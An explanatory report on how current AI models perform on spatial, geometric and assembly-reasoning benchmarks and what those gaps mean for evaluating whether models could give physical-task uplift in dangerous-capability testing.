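# Spatial and Geometric Reasoning Gaps in AI and What They Mean for Dangerous Capability Evaluations

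## What do spatial skills have to do with tests for dangerous capabilities?

Spatial reasoning is the ability to tell where things are, which way they face, and how they would look or fit if moved. People use it to pack a suitcase, read a map or follow a mechanical drawing. Large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are less reliable at it than at answering written questions, where they often match specialists. For example, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures on paper, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks.

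This mismatch matters to people who test AI models for danger because some of the harms they worry about, such as making a biological weapon, would take physical work, yet many of their tests consist of written questions. If a model writes good instructions but can't tell how two parts fit together, a high score on a written test may overstate how much it helps. The score may not overstate this if the person reading the instructions can see how the parts fit.

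### The tests and the decisions they feed

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a believable route to harm. The tester therefore has to ask what the model adds to the tools a particular person or group already has.

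AI companies run these evaluations on their own models and also bring in private evaluators and government institutes. Outsiders often work under tight limits. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), they can often only send the model questions and read its answers. The UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough for a large set of written questions but far too short for a study of people working in a laboratory. Such a study can take months to plan and run, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found when they tried one for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

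Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review a report on the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The EU's AI Act requires evaluations for the most advanced models, and New York and California require companies to report theirs publicly, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 several developers added filters to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices. A spatial weakness would be convenient for a company to find because it might let the company rule out some of that help.

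The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups tests for dangerous biological capabilities by what they examine. Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and red-teaming (experts probing a model the way an attacker would) examine the model itself, while controlled studies examine what people manage to do with it. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but Paskov and colleagues warn that on their own they predict real-world effects poorly, because they often leave out the user and the setting, especially when they use multiple-choice questions.

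### Uplift, and who gets it

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with their other resources. To measure it, researchers usually divide people at random into two groups, give one group the model, and compare the results. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, says the comparison is with a "status quo" such as the internet. Paskov and colleagues call the word "uplift" a misnomer, because in some of these studies the people with AI do no better.

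Researchers can't use real weapons-related tasks as tests, because doing so would be dangerous and might accidentally violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that need the same skills.

Assembling flat-pack furniture is a good model of the problem. Jarrett (2015), in *Are women really better than men at furniture assembly (as IKEA claim)?*, reports that psychologists in Norway had 80 students build an IKEA kitchen trolley. Half had the step-by-step manual, and the other half had only a picture of the finished trolley. Replacing the manual with a chatbot would make this an uplift study.

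Among the men, the manual raised the average construction score from 7.6 to 8.9 out of 10 and cut the time from 24.8 to 22.5 minutes. Among the women, the score rose from 5.7 to 7.5 and the time fell from 28.4 to 23.7 minutes. The same manual was worth more to the people who did worse without it. Both sexes reported similar experience with furniture. Much of the difference in accuracy seems to have come from mental rotation, the ability to turn an object in the mind's eye: once the researchers allowed for it, that difference disappeared. (It was a small sample of students, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.)

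A model's uplift depends on who is using it. A novice may need help with everything from the name of a part to the feel of a tool, while an expert may need only one missing fact. CSIS compares this to a ladder on which each person starts at a different height and AI adds some rungs but not others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate about whether harmful capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or let novices do things they otherwise could not. A model's weak spatial reasoning should hinder experts less, since they have probably built something similar before and can see what the instructions mean.

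### Knowing, planning, picturing and doing

Building a wardrobe from a box of panels and a booklet of wordless drawings takes four abilities that discussions of AI often treat as one.

Assembling flat-pack furniture takes four different abilities. The first is knowing facts, such as that the round metal fitting is a cam lock and that turning it with a screwdriver tightens it. The second is planning the procedure, such as sliding the back panel into its grooves before the top closes them off. The third is picturing the physical arrangement, such as seeing which of two mirror-image side panels the drawing shows and which edge goes to the wall. Someone who knows every part can still get this wrong and attach the left side upside down. The fourth is doing the work, such as holding that panel upright with one hand while driving a screw straight with the other, and stopping before the chipboard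 splits.

Tests on AI models separate these abilities quite cleanly. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, using the manuals for 29 IKEA products and videos of people assembling them. One task was to put three consecutive steps in order. When written descriptions replaced the drawings, accuracy on this task rose by an average of 23.6 percentage points across the 17 open models. The models could do much of the planning when they didn't have to interpret the drawings.

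Models had more trouble matching a drawing to the real scene. When asked which of four drawings showed the step in a video clip, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to pick the drawing for the next step, it was right 41.7% of the time. Adding written descriptions to the drawings made the open models slightly worse at the matching task on average.

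These scores date from April 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the descriptions from the drawings, and 127 of its 132 descriptions agreed fully with the known parts and connections. So a strong model could already extract a good deal of information from a single clean drawing, but relating that drawing to hands and half-built furniture on a cluttered floor was harder.

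Picturing involves several abilities. Ishikawa and Newcombe (2021), in *Why spatial is special in education, learning, and everyday activities*, describe spatial thinking as ranging from imagining a molecule's structure to finding the way through an unfamiliar town. They note that people with low spatial ability often struggle with diagrams that their teachers assume are easy. Psychologists have no settled list of the components of spatial ability, as *The relationship between spatial ability self-efficacy and visualization performance* notes. Geometric reasoning is the part of spatial reasoning that concerns shapes, lengths, angles and coordinates. One example is working out whether a 60-centimetre shelf will fit into a 59.5-centimetre gap.

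Physical reasoning is a separate skill from spatial reasoning. It means predicting what objects and materials will do when someone handles, cuts, heats or pushes them, such as whether a half-built frame will stay up when the builder lets go. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023) gave people five physical reasoning tasks, including judging which way a tower of blocks would fall and which of two colliding bowling balls was heavier. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and differences in spatial ability and working memory did not explain this. AI models' skills may not divide the same way as people's, but it would be rash to treat a model's score on rotating shapes as a measure of its physical reasoning.

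AI is even further from being able to carry out physical tasks. *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot arms on assembling three IKEA products in simulation. One conventional planning program received the exact position of every part, so it did not have to work out where anything was. It played back its planned movements without correcting them, and completed the hardest item, a chair, in only 37% of attempts.

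### What text leaves out

Turning a correct picture into a finished wardrobe depends largely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". EBSCO's reference entry on tacit knowledge gives the example of an apprentice who learns a craft by watching a master and practising. Another standard example is riding a bicycle, which a child has to practise even after reading how the pedals and steering work.

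The reason text conveys tacit knowledge badly depends on the kind of knowledge. The British sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which the online library Monoskop summarises in its entry *Harry Collins*. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person can't describe, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of its language.

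Assembling flat-pack furniture involves all of these kinds of tacit knowledge. Experienced assemblers leave every screw slightly loose until the last one is in, a tip that would be easy to include in the instructions but happens to be missing. The feel of a screw about to strip its hole is somatic knowledge, which words can't convey to someone who has never felt it. A wordless manual works only for readers who share its conventions, such as a cross through a picture to mean "don't do this".

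A text-based model may therefore have some tacit knowledge to offer. Experienced people reveal relational knowledge in passing in forum posts and troubleshooting guides, and a model trained on enough of them can pass it on. The virology result for o3 looks like an example. It is much weaker evidence about somatic skill, because troubleshooting on paper doesn't involve handling instruments.

### Weak model or unskilled user?

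When physical work done with an AI model's help goes wrong, the model may have misunderstood the scene, or the user may have followed good advice badly. Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a clear case of the model getting the scene wrong at Los Alamos National Laboratory. While designing their study, they had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound as well as text, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1 model and text prompts, but because they changed the model and the medium together, it is hard to know which made the difference.

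In the other failure, the chatbot describes the side panel correctly and the user follows every word, but the screw goes in crooked. An observer may not be able to tell the two failures apart.

A model's spatial weakness and its users' abilities call for different tests. To find the weakness, an evaluator can show the model drawings and photographs with known answers and mark its responses, without involving users. To find out what users can do, an evaluator needs people, parts and a way to measure what they build. Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a similar line between uplift in knowledge and what they call "real uplift", where an untrained person becomes able to carry out the work competently. In biology, they think the main barrier for such a person is more often skill than knowledge.

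If novices build a bad wardrobe with a chatbot's help, the trial doesn't show whether the model's spatial reasoning was to blame. Researchers could add another group of novices who get help from a skilled assembler on a video call. If that group also builds bad wardrobes, better spatial reasoning in the model probably wouldn't have helped the chatbot group.

### The claim and its rivals

Weak spatial reasoning may keep AI from helping much with physical work. This claim holds only if models do badly at the spatial part of a job, users get stuck on that part, and no other help with it is available. Poor benchmark scores support only the first condition. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. That result is consistent with the claim, but it would be equally consistent with the models understanding every scene and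 the novices lacking manual skill.

A rival claim is that users supply the missing spatial skill themselves. Someone with the panel in front of them can turn it over and try it the other way round, so the model only has to provide knowledge and a plan. The trolley experiment gives this some support, since even students without steps to follow averaged 5.7 or 7.6 out of 10 for what they built. But participants with weaker mental rotation spent longer with the manual, apparently to compensate. Users may be least able to supply the skill when they most need help, which makes the claim more convincing for experts than for novices.

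The other rival explanation is that tools supply the skill: design software, cameras, simulators or robots. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements completed 80% of assemblies on average, with magnets in place of screws. The network also detected when each step was complete. When the researchers instead used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that processed images once a second, to detect this, success fell to 6%, even though the same kind of trained network still moved the arms. So a specialised tool did make up for the gap, but the strong general model was a poor substitute for it.

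These accounts lead to different predictions. If spatial weakness is the bottleneck, uplift should be smallest on tasks that depend on shape and fit, and it should grow as models' spatial scores improve. If users make up for the weakness, people should gain even from a model with poor spatial scores, and those who already work with their hands should need the least spatial help from it. If tools make up for it, the score of a model tested alone is of little use to an evaluator, and evaluators should test the model together with the software and machines that a user could plausibly get.

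## How far behind people are models at spatial tasks?

In September 2026 Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that the company's new GPT-6 Astra model had closed the gap, according to Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026). In October Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reported in *SPACECAST-BENCH* that the best of 21 models scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people, on questions about real rooms, many of them about how a change would rearrange the room.

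These reports don't quite contradict each other, because GPT-6 Astra was not among the 21 models. More generally, studies that compare models with people tend to use models that the leading companies have since replaced, and results for the newest models often include only a limited comparison with people.

Performance depends at least as much on the task as on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 99% on a set of spatial problems written in words, but 37.7% on Li and colleagues' rooms, where guessing would score 25.9%.

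### Photographs of cluttered places

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions about photographs of everyday scenes. The average photograph contains about 21 objects, 12 of them only partly visible. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional shape. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and a version that the model has to answer in its own words.

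On questions with four options, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93% and people scored 87.57%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model was a little under halfway between guessing and human performance.

Both people and models did worse without the answer options. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%, and people scored 64.93%. A human score that low suggests that some questions are ambiguous without the options, or that some reasonable answers were marked wrong. The gap between people and the best model shrank from 33 percentage points to 24 because people's scores fell further.

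The study came out in February 2026, but most of the models it tested were small or already ageing. From Anthropic it tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and from OpenAI it tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 flagship, scored 50.07% on the multiple-choice version. The results are good evidence that cluttered photographs were hard for models like these, but we can't infer much from them about how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

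In an earlier study, *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (known as EASI), Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the full-size GPT-5 and other leading models of the time on about 24,000 questions from eight existing benchmarks. They gave every model the same instructions, scored the answers consistently and sorted the tasks into six abilities.

In the version from November 2025, GPT-5 matched people at estimating measurements, such as the size of a room, and at describing how objects in a single view relate to each other. It was well behind at four other abilities:

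- working out an object's full shape from a few views
- imagining a scene from a different viewpoint
- reasoning about things that fold, bend or fit together
- solving longer problems that combine several abilities, such as finding a way through a large, changing environment

Matching people at measurement may be less impressive than it sounds, because people may not be very good at it. A photograph alone doesn't show how big anything in it is, as Cai and colleagues point out, so people have to guess from the usual sizes of doors and chairs. In SpatiaLab, size and scale was GPT-5-mini's weakest category, at 44.84%.

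The four weak abilities matter more for physical work, such as telling a wardrobe's mirror-image side panels apart. But GPT-5 solved some shape problems that earlier models could not, so models were already improving in 2025.

### Predicting the result of a move

Someone following instructions has to know where things are now and where they will be after the next step. Li and colleagues built SpaceCast-Bench to test the second ability. A model is given a series of pictures of a real room and a description of a change, then answers a question about the changed room without seeing it. In one of their examples, a robot fetching an envelope from under a book has to predict that sliding the book will also move the cup on top of it.

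The researchers computed the correct answers to all 3,862 questions from 3D scans of 182 scenes, and at least two people checked each question. This makes the benchmark unusually clean, because geometry determines whether an answer is correct.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model, scored about 67% when nothing in the room changed, 69% when the whole room turned, and 45% when one object moved or disappeared. Turning the room leaves every object in the same place relative to the others, but moving one object changes some of those relations and not the rest, as most steps in a physical procedure do.

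Models were better at identifying what would move than where it would go. Qwen3.7-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 80.4% on naming everything that would move along with an object, but 53.0% on questions about direction. General knowledge about cups and books is enough to tell that a cup will move with the book beneath it, but telling whether the cup is now to the left of the lamp requires knowing how the room is laid out.

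Models can also fail to update when they do see the change. Stanford AI Lab found that agents (models that act over many steps) running on GPT-5.2 often stuck to an object's old position or orientation after seeing it in a new one. With image input, the lab's measure of this error reached 68.9% for orientation.

Targeted training can narrow the SpaceCast-Bench gap, so it shouldn't be treated as permanent. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that anyone can download, on questions like the ones in their benchmark. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than any of the 21 models had scored. Some of that gain surely came from practicing similar questions, but the trained model also improved on average across six other spatial benchmarks. Six of the 21 models had already been specially trained for spatial tasks, but they scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing.

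### Making things that fit

Answering a question about a room is easier than producing a design that works. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (2026) had models produce coordinates, shapes or sequences of moves, and checked the results with programs. The 22 tasks include packing boxes, fitting pipes into a loop, building a Lego dome and reshaping land so that rain collects in the right places.

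GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.9%. These scores are relative to a perfect answer, and many people would fall short of that too. All three models did best on compact geometry puzzles, worse on building tasks, and worst on tasks that needed a long plan.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 90% on the pipes and 100% on the rain, but 0% on the Lego dome, on designing interlocking parts and on levelling terrain, though each of those zeros comes from fewer than ten problems. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 on only one of these tasks could greatly overestimate or underestimate its spatial ability.

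### Spatial problems in words

Models do far better when someone has already turned the scene into words and numbers. In Snorkel AI's text-only test, *SnorkelSpatial*, the model reads about a square board with a few particles on it, follows a list of up to 200 moves and turns, and then says where a particle is or which way it faces. GPT-4.1 solved 14.55% of the 330 problems, GPT-5 solved 73.94% and GPT-5.4 solved 99%. Snorkel has since archived the test.

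Few people could follow 200 moves without a pencil, so the best models are probably ahead of people at this task. It's an odd sort of spatial skill, though, because a short computer program could do the same by updating a few numbers after each move, without picturing anything.

Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* is closer to practical work. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wants models that can place and move objects in augmented reality. The test has 80 questions, which describe scenes in text. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the sixteen models, with 75 correct answers (93.8%). All five of its mistakes were among the twelve questions about calculating directions and movements with vectors, and no model got more than seven of those twelve right.

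All sixteen models failed two questions, one on finding the direction to the left and one on giving a turning angle with the correct sign. Models often gave the right instead of the left. Some failures in this category came from the strict marking, since an answer could fail for leaving out a required operation or the final answer line. Even so, a model that scores 94% overall can mix up left and right, which ruins a job that involves a pair of mirror-image panels.

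### The newest models

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* is one of the few spatial tests that compare models from late 2026 with people. An AI agent gets about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments, keeping notes as it goes. On a scale where 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people.

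Google DeepMind lists lower scores for other companies' models on the same scale, written as percentages: 51.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 49.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. People score about nine points higher than Astra, so Power's statement that Astra had closed the gap doesn't hold for this task.

The tie between Gemini and people is weaker evidence than it looks. The human score covers only some of the apartments, according to *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If those apartments were harder than average, people are better at this task than the tie suggests. The human score is also far below that of a perfect plan, and an architect might do better.

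The scoring is also lenient. It compares which rooms connect to which, along with details such as the number of doors, but not how closely the drawing overlaps the true plan, so a mirror image of the apartment earns the same score as the correct plan. That's reasonable for testing whether a model has understood a layout, but a mirror-image plan couldn't be used to fit a kitchen.

Models are improving quickly on at least one spatial task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a test, tracked by Epoch AI, in which a model has to find the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled IKEA furniture. In November 2025 the best model found it 28% of the time. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra found it about 80% of the time, although it was still too slow to guide someone in real time.

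This task is much closer to helping a person with a physical job than any grid puzzle is. Liu and colleagues' results for IKEA manuals date from the middle of that rise, so they are probably out of date, although the two tasks are different and their scores can't be compared directly.

### Why the scores disagree

The age of the models can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5.4 got both the 99% and the 37.7%. Much of the difference comes from how the problem is presented to the model. *SpatialBench*, a 2026 workshop paper on small mazes, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of them when they were presented as raw lists of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), but 34% when they were presented as visual grids.

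A photograph is usually a more realistic input than a table of coordinates for testing how well a model can help with physical work, because users have phone cameras and seldom have coordinates. But users can also describe what they see, and a good description would make the problem somewhat more like the ones models solve well.

When Vira and Harris let models run code and search the web, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 57.6% to 64.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose to 66.4%. The gains were largest where a calculation could replace spatial reasoning. GPT-5.2's score on joining points into triangles by a standard geometric rule rose from 16% to 64%, because existing software can do this. But its score on the planning tasks fell by about eight points.

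The reasoning budget, meaning how much a model may write while working on a problem, can matter even more. On Vira and Harris's compact geometry puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 4% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and 76% with about 33,000. Doubling the higher limit didn't help. Rodriguez Salgado (2026) reports in *From Pixels to BFS* that GPT-5.4 solved 91% of a set of maze pictures, but calls such scores misleading because they can come from brute-force search.

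Snap found no benefit from extra reasoning in its earlier runs, where scores stayed flat or dropped by two points. The two findings are compatible, because extra reasoning helps a model search through many possibilities but won't help much if the model starts out with left and right reversed.

The rest of the harness, the software around a model in a test, also affects the score. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

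Some of the largest gaps come from tests of weak models. *Step-by-Step Evaluation of Agents With Spatial-Gym* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding paths through grid puzzles. The best, GPT-OSS 120B, which anyone can download, solved 16.0%, 82 percentage points behind people. It scored 52.73% on SnorkelSpatial, where GPT-5.4 scored 99%, so the 82-point gap is probably a poor guide to how the strongest models would do. The same caution applies to SpatiaLab, because its best model on open-ended questions, GPT-5-mini, scored 45.45% on SnorkelSpatial.

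Human scores deserve as much suspicion as the models' scores. People got about 65% on SpatiaLab's open-ended questions and 0.586 on Blueprint-Bench 2, so a model could match them and still make many mistakes. An average person looking at photographs is also the wrong comparison for some purposes. A user standing in the room can walk round the object and pick it up, which no one answering SpatiaLab's questions could do.

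### Skill by skill

The table gives the best evidence for each skill. Where the newest model tested is GPT-5, the comparison with people is about a year old, and current models may well do better.

| Skill | Standing against people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following moves and turns described in words | Probably ahead | GPT-5.4 scored 99% (Snorkel AI) |
| Working out a floor plan from photographs | Level, with a weak human score | Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586 (Andon Labs) |
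| Estimating sizes, and relating objects in one view | Level in November 2025 | GPT-5 (Cai and colleagues) |
| Answering questions about cluttered photographs | Behind, but the models were small or old | 54.93% against 87.57% (Wasi and colleagues) |
| Understanding a room and predicting changes to it | Behind in October 2026, with no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model tested | 58.0% against 87.2% (Li and colleagues) |
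| Working out full shapes and imagining other viewpoints | Behind in November 2025; old result | GPT-5 (Cai and colleagues) |
| Reasoning about folding, bending and assembly | Behind in November 2025; old result | GPT-5 (Cai and colleagues); GPT-6 Astra has since found about 80% of furniture mistakes (gen-ai.news) |
| Designing objects and plans that meet every requirement | Unclear, because the scores measure distance from a perfect answer | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.6% (Vira and Harris) |
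| Keeping left and right straight in 3D calculations | Unclear, but unreliable | No model got more than 7 of 12 right (Snap) |

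## Why do models fail at spatial tasks, and how do they work around it?

A chatbot that is shown a photograph of a half-built wardrobe and asked which way round the next panel goes can give the same wrong answer for several reasons. It may have missed a detail in the photograph, failed to relate the photograph to earlier ones, lost track of what the person had already done, or learned too little about how furniture goes together.

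Researchers tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing the photograph with a written description. The cause matters because some of these problems are easier for users to work around than others.

### Reading the picture

In a vision-language model, a separate network called the image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model then processes these lists in sequence, much as it processes words. In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) attribute spatial mistakes to two common design choices: the type of encoder, and the flattening of a two-dimensional picture into a one-dimensional sequence. Changing the encoder and adding two-dimensional position information affected how well models did, but didn't close the gap in spatial reasoning.

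The encoder often keeps more spatial information than the model's answers suggest. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations must contain that information.

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested models on pictures of red and blue dots. The two sets of dots formed the same pattern, except that one was shifted, turned or resized, and the model had to say how. Four small open models got 47–52% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. Yet probes on image encoders found the right direction 83–85% of the time, and probes on the last layer of the language models did about as well. The information reached the last layer without affecting the answer. When the researchers supplied the dots as written coordinates, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points.

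Probes recovered shifts and changes of size almost perfectly, but rotations only 57–78% of the time, so the encoders probably lose some detail about rotation.

Outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the models' internals. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77–83% on the same kinds of question, compared with 84–94% for untrained people. Whatever holds back the small models seems to affect the large ones much less.

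*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in school geometry. Its 2,500 problems include deciding whether three points lie on a line and finding the midpoint of a segment. The model must answer immediately, and any answer that includes written working is marked wrong. On the multiple-choice problems, the best model scored about 65% and people about 74.5%. A probe on an unmodified image encoder reached 93% on eight kinds of yes-or-no problem when the drawings showed whole figures, but 73% when they showed only the points.

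NoReGeo tests something like geometric intuition, which would matter for guiding a moving hand when there's no time to think. For most other jobs, it's a harsh test of how much a model could help, because a user would normally let the model work the problem out. The scores are also old, since the best-known models tested were from the GPT-4.1 family.

### Combining views into one layout

A model can read each picture correctly and still fail to work out how the pictures fit together. *Theory of Space* (2026) is the study behind Stanford AI Lab's finding that agents stick to an object's old position. For it, Zhang, Huang and colleagues built sets of three connected rooms containing twelve objects. The model toured the rooms and received each view either as a picture or as a short description, such as that a chair was near and to the front left.

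GPT-5.2 answered 57.1% of questions about the layout correctly from pictures and 90.4% from descriptions, although the tour with descriptions was more thorough. When the researchers used the shorter kind of tour for both, GPT-5.2 still scored 83.9% from descriptions.

GPT-5.2 also had to write down its map of the rooms as it explored. Its final maps scored 80% for accuracy when it worked from descriptions and 32% from pictures. It did worst on which way objects were facing. With four directions to choose from, it got 20% right, no better than guessing. It also moved some correctly placed objects to the wrong place in later versions of the map.

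When the researchers gave the model the correct map, it answered about 95% of the questions correctly. So it could use a layout perfectly well but couldn't reliably build one from pictures. (These maps are flat floor plans, so the result says less about whether a model can picture a solid object, such as a bracket, from several sides.)

### Losing track of position

*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tested models on mazes described as lists of coordinates instead of pictures. DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of mazes that were three squares wide, but only 6% of those that were ten squares wide. GPT-4o solved none of the ten-wide mazes, yet when asked separate questions about them, it picked the right branch at a junction 62% of the time and the right general direction 76% of the time. The models could also list the open squares in a row almost perfectly at every size, so they weren't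 failing to read the maze.

Much of the collapse comes from errors compounding across junctions. A model that chooses correctly at each junction with probability *p* gets all *n* junctions on a route right with probability *p*^*n*. In the ten-wide mazes, the three models averaged 48% on single junctions, and a route had about 5.5 junctions. 0.48^5.5 is about 0.02, which matches the 2% of mazes they solved.

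The models also chose the right branch less often when they reached a junction in the middle of a route (30% of the time) than when asked about one on its own (48%). In mazes thirty squares wide, the figures were 12% and 40%. The models also increasingly "moved" to squares that weren't next to the one they were in, which suggests they were losing track of their position.

A simple program made up for much of this. It followed corridors, backed out of dead ends and consulted the model only at junctions. With its help, GPT-4o's success rate in ten-wide mazes rose from 0% to 80%, but it was almost zero in the largest mazes.

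Models seem especially likely to lose track of which way they are facing. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), a set of text-based spatial problems, even strong models' accuracy fell from almost perfect on short routes to 60–80% on long ones. Models made far fewer mistakes when the instructions used compass directions, which don't change when the traveller turns. This fits Snap's finding that models mix up left and right.

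The three models in the maze study date from 2024, and newer ones are far better at this in text, as GPT-5.4's result on Snorkel AI's test shows. A model working with pictures or real objects has to read each new position as well as remember it, so a good score in text doesn't show that it would do well with either.

### Too little experience of physical work

Models plausibly lack training data on physical work, since much of that knowledge is tacit. This lack of data is the hardest cause to isolate, and none of the experiments above does so. A clean test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a lot of extra video of people assembling things, and compare them on tasks that neither had seen.

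Training on spatial questions helps, but sometimes only with similar questions. About 1,000 training examples brought small models up to the overall accuracy of the leading models on Gazak and colleagues' dot questions, whereas using a model more than four times as large added only 3.6 percentage points. But training on ordinary *x*-*y* grids didn't improve accuracy on the same questions on circular grids. The small models seem to have learned how to answer one type of question and not much about space in general. The training for SpaceCast-Bench carried over better to other tests, so narrow learning isn't inevitable.

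### Turning a picture into a grid

Models can sometimes avoid these weaknesses by turning a spatial problem into a different kind of problem. The clearest example comes from MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures in Rodriguez Salgado's *From Pixels to BFS*. To solve a maze, a model had to give every move of a shortest route or recognise that there was no route. In March 2026 the benchmark covered 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the 100 standard mazes and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. In April, GPT-5.5 solved 96%.

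The models typically copied the picture into a grid of characters and then searched the grid move by move. The left grid below shows a small maze as a model might write it, with S for the start, G for the goal and # for a wall. The right grid shows the same maze after a breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest route.

```
S . # .        0 1 # 5
# . . .        # 2 3 4
. . # .        4 3 # 5
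. # G .        5 # 7 6
```

The search labels the start 0 and every open square next to it 1. It then labels every unlabelled open square next to a 1 with a 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. The goal gets a 7, so the shortest route takes seven moves. Following the numbers back from 7 to 0 gives the route: right, down, right, right, down, down, left.

The model can do all of this without looking at the maze again, but an error in its copy can make the route wrong. If the model misses the wall directly above the goal, the same search produces a five-move route that goes through that wall.

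Claude models failed in much this way. They could search a maze well enough but couldn't reliably copy it from a picture. Claude Opus 4.6 copied a 9-by-9 maze that had no solution as an 11-by-11 maze, then found a 14-move route through the walls. When Rodriguez Salgado supplied the correct grid as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of the 100 mazes, compared with at most 6 from pictures. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 from text and 31 from pictures.

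GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem when it had to answer without reasoning first. It could read the pictures, since it solved all eight mazes with few or no walls, but it solved only 12 of the 100 mazes overall. Two models can therefore get similarly poor scores on the same pictures for different reasons.

The evidence for the copying strategy is strongest for the Claude models, because their working was visible. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the evidence is less direct and rests partly on how many more mazes they solved when they could write more. Telling models to trace the route by eye, without drawing a grid, didn't help. Sonnet 4.6 drew one anyway, and GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 without that instruction.

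### The same maze in another format

How well a model handles a maze can depend on how the maze is written as text. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the SpatialBench result mentioned earlier, compared a list of which squares connect with a "visual grid", which shows the maze as rows of characters, like the one above. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86% with the list to 34% with the grid, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 78% to 26%. GPT-5-mini scored about 30% with both.

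The image encoder can't explain the drop, because none was involved. The list gives every connection explicitly, but to use the rows, a model has to work out which characters sit above and below each other while reading them in a line. These models probably failed at that step.

The list helped only when the prompt told Gemini to think step by step. Without that instruction, Gemini solved 8% of the mazes when given the list and 34% when given the rows. So someone who tested Gemini with only one format and one prompt could have reached very different conclusions about its ability to solve mazes, depending on which they chose.

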